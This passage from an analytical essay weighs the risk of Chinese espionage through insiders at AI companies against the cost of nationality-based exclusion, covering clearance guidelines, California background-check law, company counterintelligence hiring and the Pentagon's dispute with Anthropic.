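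The guidelines state that the government doesn't discriminate by national origin. A relative abroad counts against an applicant if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation, and officials must consider whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets. An applicant can answer the concern by showing, for instance, deep and long-standing ties to the United States, but officials must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

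In practice, this has been hard on applicants with families in China. The Pentagon's Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over clearances for contractors' staff, refused a clearance to a man who had left China at 16 and been an American citizen since 2002, because of his wife's frequent contact with her close relatives in China. In *ISCR Case No. 20-01188*, one of the office's judges likewise refused an applicant over family ties through a spouse (Matchinski, 2022). In another case, the appeal board held that China's record of spying put "a heavy burden of proof" on an applicant whose parents and brothers lived there (ClearanceJobs, 2014).

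Bloomberg's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* examined more than 26,000 clearance decisions for federal contractors since 1996. From 2000 to 2009, the Pentagon refused 44 per cent of applicants with connections to China, the same rate as for applicants with links to other countries. From 2010 onwards, it refused 61 per cent of those with connections to China. The sample probably consists largely of disputed cases, since the government approves most routine applications, so these figures don't measure an ordinary Chinese-American applicant's chance of refusal. But the increase shows that written guidelines leave officials plenty of room to become stricter about one country, though they may have been right to do so if China was spying more.

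Disqualifying everyone who has a close relative in China would seriously weaken individual vetting as an alternative to a nationality ban. Suppose that 90 per cent of the 300 Chinese nationals in the invented lab have close relatives in China, as do 10 per cent of the other 700, many of them Americans born in China. The lab would exclude 270 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 340 people in total, compared with 300 under a ban on Chinese nationals.

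A lab can reduce this effect by treating relatives abroad as a reason to ask questions rather than to refuse access. It could ask, for instance, whether a relative works for the security services or whether anyone has tried to contact the researcher through the family. It could also give more weight to concealment, because most Chinese researchers have family in China, but far fewer would hide a second job or a payment from a Chinese ministry when asked directly. If the lab still refused most Chinese applicants for a role, it would have reason to suspect that its test was measuring nationality.

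SEAD-4 would need other changes too. It requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", which is an odd demand to make of a Chinese citizen who has simply taken a job in San Francisco. A company has more use for evidence that the employee keeps secrets, tells the truth about outside work and isn't under pressure from anyone.

### California's law on background checks

Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs many background checks. It applies when an employer uses an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must explain in writing what the inquiry covers and get the candidate's written permission. If the candidate wants a copy, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report, according to Public.Law's *Civil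 Code section 1786.16*.

Someone whose rights under ICRAA an employer has violated can claim at least $10,000 per violation, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, calls ICRAA "an especially annoying statute". The law covers information from any source, whereas the comparable federal definition covers only interviews with people such as neighbours and associates.

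Lyons told senators that the law effectively prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because candidates can ask to see a report that should be kept from them. A candidate working for a foreign government could learn from the report which payments and contacts investigators had found and which they had missed. Lyons wants Congress to override state laws like ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to make these checks.

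He is right about the danger of showing a spy the file, but ICRAA doesn't forbid the checks and is less of an obstacle than he implies. The duties to notify the candidate and provide a copy don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The version of the law in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009) also let an agency withhold most of its non-public sources from someone inspecting its files. These provisions help more with investigating an existing employee than with routine checks on new applicants, whom the company has no particular reason to suspect.

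Companies can also do more of the screening themselves. Under the version of the law in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), an employer that didn't use an outside agency had a narrower duty to hand over the public records it collected. The largest AI companies now have the staff for this. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and that OpenAI hired 22. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so a small start-up would still have to rely on an agency.

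### Why candidates should be able to answer an accusation

California's legislature wrote ICRAA to make reporting agencies act with fairness, impartiality and respect for privacy, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786*. Those aims matter even more in a search for spies, because most of the people it flags will be innocent. An agency might report that an engineer called Wei Zhang has taken money from a Chinese talent programme when the money went to someone else with the same name. The engineer could quickly correct the mistake, but only after learning what the report says. If the lab rejects the application without disclosing the report, it loses a good engineer and never discovers the mistake.

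Automated checks could produce many such errors. The Pentagon plans to use AI to vet the China ties of professors it funds, after a watchdog criticised it for having too few staff. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) quotes experts who warn that AI may misunderstand research partnerships and so hide real espionage unless humans make the final judgement. False alarms also take up investigators' time, which can let a spy go unnoticed.

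The government's clearance system gives applicants a chance to respond. The Defense Department sent the man who left China at 16 a written statement of its reasons, so he knew what to address when he responded and requested a hearing. He lost, as did most people in the samples of appeals that a RAND report on clearances mentions. If Congress overrode ICRAA without replacing it, a job applicant at an AI company could have fewer rights than someone applying to see military secrets.

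Khawam and Schnabel want Congress to override only ICRAA's procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive roles. That seems much better than a general exemption for technology companies, though the flagged engineer still wouldn't know what the accusation was. Congress could require the employer to disclose the substance of an accusation without its source, and let an independent reviewer see the full file. The engineer would learn, for example, that someone had reported a talent-programme payment, but not who had reported it. Since this would also tell a real spy what the employer had heard, the reviewer might sometimes have to withhold the substance too.

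### Discrimination by origin and citizenship

Federal law limits how employers can use screening results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids much discrimination by citizenship status. That protection covers citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, but not people on work visas.

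A lab might be able to refuse a post to everyone on a temporary visa. If it accepted Indian researchers on those visas and refused Chinese ones, it would probably be discriminating by national origin. A rule about relatives abroad could also be unlawful, even if it applied to everyone, if it excluded far more people of one origin and the lab couldn't show that the job required it.

The law makes exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes, so a company can refuse a foreign employee unlicensed access to controlled technology, but it runs a legal risk if it adds a stricter nationality rule of its own. A company that declines to add such a rule may be protecting its supply of researchers, but it may also just be following its lawyers' advice.

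Legal limits on interview questions also make vetting harder. RAND notes that clearance investigators ask about citizenship, contact with foreigners, debts and marriage, all of which are legally off-limits in interviews for non-sensitive jobs. State employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring that Toner considers essential against insider threats, so she suggested that Congress clarify how much of it AI companies may do. Clear rules would also let employees find out in advance which questions they had to answer.

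### What has come of the government's offer to help

Intelligence agencies can see foreign ties that an employer can't, so their help could make vetting considerably more accurate. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" sharing information about threats, testing companies' defences and "assisting with personnel vetting", so officials could meet the deadline without helping to vet anyone.

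There is no public sign so far that they have helped with vetting. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the National Security Agency (NSA) was taking a key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, though its deputy director wouldn't name the companies involved. In December, the agency announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), mentions protecting people but not vetting them. The government might be vetting employees in secret, and it would have good reasons not to announce which ones it was checking.

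Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could recommend whether a company should give someone access, without showing its secret evidence to the employer or the candidate. This might also avoid some of California's requirements. But neither the company nor the employee could check the recommendation. If the NSA told a lab not to give an engineer access to its weights and offered no explanation, the lab would be taking a huge risk by ignoring the warning, so the recommendation would in practice be an order.

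AI companies also have reason to be wary of screening because a government that was angry with a company could recommend against its best foreign researchers. Anthropic has already warned investors that the government might take immigration or visa action against its staff because of the company's views on AI policy. An appeal to an independent body with access to the secret evidence would reduce this danger, but it would take time and require more people with clearances.

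### When the records are in China

A background check depends on the records available to the employer. An American company can usually confirm that an applicant worked at Google or has a criminal conviction in California. It is far less likely to find out about a secret contract or a second salary in China. Lyons adds that some researchers recruited through talent programmes don't know that the Chinese government is behind the organisation sponsoring them. These researchers can't disclose the connection even if they answer every question honestly.

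Suppose that, because of these gaps, the check in the invented lab catches only 20 per cent of compromised Chinese nationals but still catches 60 per cent of other compromised researchers. It then stops an average of one of the three compromised researchers, instead of 1.8. The lab could compensate by failing anyone with an incomplete record, but nearly all its Chinese researchers would have gaps somewhere, so this would again be close to a nationality ban. The SEAD-4 rule that doubts count against the applicant has the same drawback.

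The objection is strongest for someone who arrives directly from a Chinese company. It is much weaker for the many Chinese researchers who came to America for graduate school, because they have five or ten years of American employment, tax and travel records by the time they apply. A lab could give someone with a short record less access at first and extend it as the record grew. The lab would lose some useful work in the early years, but far less than if it refused to hire the person.

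Screeners who knew more about an applicant would still have to interpret what they learned. The Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI was openly a part-time partner in a venture capital fund for Middle Eastern technology, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Screeners could easily have found this by reviewing his outside activities, but plenty of engineers have outside investments and ties to the region they grew up in.

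### Pressure that begins after hiring

Even a perfect check at hiring can't reveal that someone will be recruited later. The Google engineer Linwei Ding, for example, had his first known contact with a recruiter in China only after he joined the company. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend continuous vetting for the most sensitive posts. Some companies have also hired people to look for security risks among existing staff. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles.

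Screening employees by nationality doesn't address the risks from managers' outside relationships. If a chief executive had an affair with an executive at another company whom Chinese intelligence had recruited, a ban on Chinese employees wouldn't prevent the relationship, because she wouldn't work for his company. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that other people in a company need a way to intervene when the boss won't listen to warnings.

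Threats against relatives can also start at any time, and Lyons says Beijing uses exit bans, which stop people from leaving China, as another form of pressure. But one applicant told the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals that he had researched reported espionage cases and found coercion through loved ones to be extremely rare. He argued that a rational government would consider such threats too risky, presumably because the victim might go to the authorities. His argument is sensible, but reported cases leave out people who gave in and were never caught.

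The argument is also a reason to make going to the authorities safer. Lyons proposes that a researcher under pressure should be able to report it and receive "protection rather than prosecution", and that people who expose talent programmes or front companies could receive immigration benefits. SEAD-4 already directs officials to consider whether a person with a clearance reported a problem voluntarily. A lab could promise that an employee who reports a threat will keep the same salary and rank, even if it has to limit the employee's access for a while. Otherwise, an engineer whose parents have just had a visit from the police will have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

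## Do AI companies in fact play the risk down?

If AI companies played down insider theft because they needed Chinese researchers, they would deny that spies were a problem or say nothing about them. They would also vet their staff poorly and resist even mild measures that would lose them few researchers. The companies with the most Chinese staff would be the most dismissive. Only the prediction about poor vetting has much evidence behind it, and most of that evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

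Poor security can have causes other than dependence on Chinese researchers. That dependence would make a company reluctant to take precautions that might drive researchers away, such as asking about their family in China, but it wouldn't stop the company from locking meeting rooms or securing laptops. If a company neglects both kinds of precaution, the cause is probably haste.

### What Gladstone AI found in 2024

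Gladstone AI, which advises federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories for its study with the State Department. Jeremie Harris, who runs the firm, told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks and others ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. The Gladstone team called some of the security assessments it saw "totally untethered to reality". Edouard Harris, the firm's technology chief, said that security was far lower still at smaller laboratories outside giants like Google and Microsoft.

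Gladstone understandably didn't say which laboratory had which problem, to protect its sources, so no company could answer a specific criticism and nobody could check whether the laboratories with the most Chinese staff had the worst problems. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment didn't necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. It had told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use its work. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper.

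Even if every detail is right, most of this is weak evidence that dependence on Chinese researchers was to blame. Using a laptop in a café is risky whoever does it, and a company could ban it without losing any staff. A better example of discounting the risk is the security official who wasn't worried because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own, but that story is third-hand.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI

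OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate, and had sent it to members of the board after a security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a warning, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

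OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the company had told him his security memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

If the remark about racism was reported accurately, someone at a leading company treated a warning about Chinese spies as prejudice, which is the most direct evidence that AI companies play the risk down. But one person in human resources doesn't set a company's estimate of the risk. The memo might also have deserved a rebuke if it treated Chinese colleagues as suspects, though a request for better-protected servers shouldn't have offended anyone.

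Aschenbrenner had a grievance against OpenAI, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect, so neither account is conclusive. Other employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, before Aschenbrenner joined. This makes it more believable that OpenAI's security was poor and that managers had heard about it, but it doesn't show whether anyone else who complained was accused of racism.

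### Have the companies kept quiet about spies?

Anthropic has warned about China more loudly than almost any other AI company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for technological sanctions on China. In September 2025, the company stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, including their operations abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Three months later, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra, submitted *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) as testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

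Anthropic's warnings about China are weaker evidence than they seem that the company is open about the risk of spying by its own staff. Sanctions and customer bans hurt its Chinese competitors and don't take away any of its researchers, although it does give up some sales. A self-interested company could therefore talk constantly about the Chinese threat and still play down the risk from its own staff.

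Companies have also acknowledged the risk involving their own employees, which is more telling. Anthropic told investors before its November listing that state-backed actors might put pressure on its existing employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advised staff in 2026 on how to avoid foreign spies, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

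A company has little reason to frighten its staff about a danger it thinks is imaginary, so this advice is better evidence of what managers believe than a statement to the press would be. But the advice is about strangers who might target employees, so we can't infer from it how seriously managers take the possibility that an employee joined with bad intentions or is already under pressure from Beijing.

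### Staff checks and the rush to hire spy-hunters

Ten days after The Washington Times published Gladstone's findings, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies had tightened their screening of employees and job candidates. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarises the report, the investment firm Sequoia had also encouraged some of the companies it backs to vet staff more closely. Both newspapers could be right, because Gladstone may have been describing the practices that the new checks were meant to change.

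Tighter screening also drew complaints. PYMNTS mentions concerns about growing xenophobia at technology companies, where many skilled workers are of Asian ancestry. A manager who feared such complaints might have avoided stricter checks even with no view on how common spies are.

Anthropic hired 33 counterintelligence staff in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs that Ma reports. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Much of this growth probably came before the October arrest at OpenAI, since companies take months to fill such jobs.

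The jobs have also become more demanding. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. It now wants a senior investigator with eight years' experience and an American security clearance, and offers $230,400 to $500,000 before shares and bonuses. The earlier advertisement shows that OpenAI was already looking for dangerous insiders before Gladstone's findings appeared.

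Both companies have also appointed former intelligence and security officials. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Constantin reports that in 2025 OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Anthropic appointed a former CIA deputy director, David Cohen, and a former NSA cybersecurity director, Dave Luber, to its national security advisory council. Such advisers and board members can be partly for show, because a company that wants government contracts has reason to appoint them even if it isn't worried about spies.

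The hiring suggests that managers think the risk is real, even though the budget is small. If all 56 of Anthropic's recruits stayed and each earned $500,000, the top of the usual range, they would cost $28 million a year, which is about what Anthropic took in every seven and a half hours in the first half of 2026. Suppose a theft would cost Anthropic $2 billion, as in the earlier invented example, and the team halves the chance of one. The team is then worth its cost only if the yearly chance of theft without it would be at least 2.8 per cent.

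That figure depends on invented numbers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it may have hired partly to reassure investors. Some of the 56 probably watch for outside hackers rather than disloyal colleagues. And the company grew very quickly over those years, so its security team may not have grown much faster than the rest of the staff. The hiring is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show whether the company's estimate is high enough.

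Security also still has weaknesses. OpenAI's offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off sensitive areas, yet prosecutors say that an engineer entered an executive meeting room without permission and hid a recorder in it. Huxiu reports that someone testing a third-party system used by Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay information within 12 hours. Neither weakness is related to protecting the supply of Chinese researchers.

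Less is known about whether the companies oppose milder measures. Their known objections were to limits on foreign staff rather than checks on individuals, but they have had few milder measures to oppose. A company that dislikes a voluntary scheme, such as the government's offer of help with vetting, can ignore it. A proposal to make vetting compulsory for everyone with access to model weights would be a better test of whether they object to checks on individuals.

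### The senators' nine questions

In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked for some of the numbers needed to test the charge properly. They sent the same letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The letter appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

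The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many of them could access model weights directly or indirectly, and how that number had changed. They also asked which jobs, if any, were closed to Chinese nationals, and how the company vetted and monitored people with special access. They asked whether the company would tell the government about a theft, and whether it believed it could keep its weights safe from Chinese thieves. The letter set a deadline of May 26, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave it as May 20.

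An article in Just Security noted after the senators' deadline that figures on foreign staff at individual companies were not public. Companies may have answered the senators in private, and they have good reason to, because figures on how many people can access the weights would also be useful to a foreign spy. The lack of published figures is therefore not a sign that anyone is hiding the risk.

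The answers would also need careful reading. In the invented lab, 300 of the 1,000 researchers are Chinese nationals and 30 people can copy the weights. If nationality made no difference to access, about nine of the 30 would be Chinese. A count of nine could mean that the company vets everyone carefully or that it has never thought about the matter. A count of zero would almost certainly mean that it excludes Chinese nationals, since the odds of that by chance are about 1 in 44,000. Neither count would show whether the company has judged the risk correctly. A fall in the total number of people with access, from 200 to 30, would be more revealing.

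The senators' questions don't quite match their worries either. Their letter describes Chinese intelligence targeting people of Chinese ethnicity and those with relatives or money in China. Many of these people are American citizens, so a count of Chinese nationals would miss them. The letter also relied on the jury's verdict against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, but the judge threw out the espionage part four months later.

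Still, figures from nine companies would allow a rough test of whether the companies that depend most on Chinese researchers take the fewest precautions. Today we have partial figures for two or three. If we ranked three companies by their share of Chinese staff and again by how lax their security is, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With nine companies, a strong relationship would be hard to explain as chance, though a weak one could easily go unnoticed. The little we know doesn't fit the prediction well. Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where about half the staff were reportedly from China, has some of the strictest limits on who may enter the building.

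### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's Chinese staff

The most serious official accusation about Chinese staff at an AI company arose from an unrelated dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

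In court papers that March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, listed Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China among the department's concerns, according to Slashdot, which quotes The Washington Post. He acknowledged that other leading AI companies employed similar people, but argued that assurances from those companies' leaders reduced the risk.

This distinction is strange, because a promise from the chief executive won't stop a Chinese engineer at OpenAI from copying a file if Beijing is pressuring that engineer. The best defense of the Pentagon's reasoning is that it trusted the other companies to run good security and report problems. In that case it should have compared the companies' security directly, since the number of Chinese employees would have been a poor measure of it.

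Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that the concern about foreign employees applied equally to many leading AI companies. It also argued that accepting the Pentagon's contract terms would not have reduced any risk from foreign employees, because the same people would have kept building the same model. Yet the government had told a court that it would have taken none of its actions against Anthropic if the company had agreed to those terms.

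The Pentagon's behaviour at the time supports Anthropic's argument. According to the brief, Michael sent Anthropic a revised offer the day after the Pentagon's formal decision and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. An official who thought Anthropic's Chinese staff were a grave danger would probably not have been so keen to sign a contract that left them all in place.

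Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the risk in this case, but its lawyers mostly argued that other companies faced the same risk. That argument was easier to win, so we can't conclude from it that Anthropic privately considers the risk large. We also can't conclude that the risk is small because the Pentagon's reasoning was weak, since lawyers often add every argument they can find, and an argument added only for extra support may still be true.

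Anthropic had to sue in two places because the government had used two different laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with the company in March, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The appeals judges said a refusal by Anthropic, not anything its employees had done, prompted that designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Former national security officials told the same court that the national security grounds were a pretext, MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026) reports.

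In August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

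A month later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. The decision dealt with a separate legal basis and left Lin's ruling in place, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon won on the product's reliability, so the decision doesn't really support what Michael wrote about Chinese staff.

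### Do those who stress the risk exaggerate it?

People who exaggerate the danger for their own benefit should also behave in recognizable ways. They would favor remedies that help them over cheaper ones that don't, and they would claim more than the evidence supports.

Palmer Luckey of Anduril fits the pattern in part, since a focus on hiring American citizens would hurt his company less than it would hurt the AI companies. Critics of foreign hiring have also long complained that it disadvantages American workers, which gives them a reason to welcome any spy story. Someone concerned only about theft should support access logs and locked rooms at least as strongly as limits on foreign hiring, even though those measures give citizens no advantage.

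Shaun Maguire's warning deserves somewhat more weight than Luckey's, because his firm, Sequoia, has invested in OpenAI, and a rule that made it harder for AI companies to recruit could cost Sequoia money. But he may not have expected such a rule to pass, and he offered no figures with his remark about Silicon Valley's naivety.

Security advisers have the most obvious financial stake in how large the risk appears, because they sell protection against it. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that thieves were taking American AI work "on a routine basis". He may know of thefts he can't discuss, but the public evidence is nowhere near enough to establish his claim. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security company, says demand for experienced people exceeds supply, but he has a commercial reason to say so. Not all advisers criticise the companies. H.R. McMaster,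 a former White House national security adviser, said the ones he works with were "doing everything they can" to reduce the threat, though praise from a paid adviser isn't independent evidence either.

The reaction to the October arrest quickly went beyond the facts. An anonymous Middle East expert told The Washington Post that the Saudi government was almost certainly involved, arguing that nobody would plant a recorder without being paid. That doesn't follow, since the buyer could have been a competitor, or there might have been no buyer. A judge has since said that there was no spy story in the case at that point, though IANS reports that investigators are still trying to learn what the engineer meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty.

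Even honest counts of suspected spying can mislead. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy seduces or befriends a target, had nearly doubled in a year. Google had warned its staff about strangers during the same year, so some of the increase may come from employees reporting encounters they would once have ignored. The agency that protects cleared defence contractors identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology, up from about 2,700, but the number of suspicious contacts reported to it fell by roughly 30 per cent. A seller of security services could quote only the rise in attempts, while a company that wanted to be left alone could quote only the fall in reports.

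While the Pentagon was warning courts about Anthropic's foreign staff, the administration was hardly treating technology theft as a top priority. According to six people cited by The New York Times, it disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint team from the Justice and Commerce departments that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A White House official replied that the administration had taken a series of actions to protect American technology, and in November 2026 the Justice Department announced a new task force on the misuse of advanced AI. Officials may therefore have been reorganising rather than losing interest, but their warnings about Anthropic would be more persuasive if they had kept the strike force.

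### Haste, employment law and honest mistakes

AI companies had other reasons to neglect security. They were racing each other, and strict security slows research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of an equally fast competitor, and dividing its staff into closed teams then slows its progress by a tenth. The competitor will catch up in two and a half years, even if nobody steals anything. A manager focused on the next product launch may well decide to put off such security measures.

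Edouard Harris calls the fear of slowing down an illusion because, in his view, the Chinese are stealing the work anyway. If theft is as common as he thinks, a company gives up little by going slower, because it is already losing its lead. It gives up much more if theft is rare, and nobody knows how common theft is.

Employment law gives companies another reason to hold back, because it makes it risky to question staff about their families or bar one nationality from certain jobs. But it can't excuse everything, since no statute prevents a company from checking who enters its boardroom.

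| What outsiders might see | Would dependence on Chinese staff explain it? | Would haste? | Would employment law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless handling of laptops and doors | No | Yes | No |
| Weak defences against hackers | No | Yes | No |
| Few questions about family in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No posts closed to Chinese nationals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Critics of the companies often cite the lack of limits on Chinese staff, but that would fit any of the three explanations. Carelessness about laptops, doors and hackers is more informative because only haste explains it, and there is good evidence of each. The companies were probably lax mainly because they were young and in a hurry. Dependence on Chinese researchers may have made them even more reluctant to ask awkward questions about people, but evidence of that is hard to find beyond Aschenbrenner's account.

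Managers may also honestly underestimate the risk because they have never known a Chinese colleague to steal. Suppose a manager has worked with 100 Chinese colleagues for five years. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of stealing in any year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no thefts in that time, and the manager would probably not have noticed every theft that did occur. Yet that rate would be a very serious risk at a company with secrets worth billions. A manager could therefore badly underestimate the risk without considering what Chinese researchers are worth to the company, and would be just as likely to do so at a company that could easily replace them.
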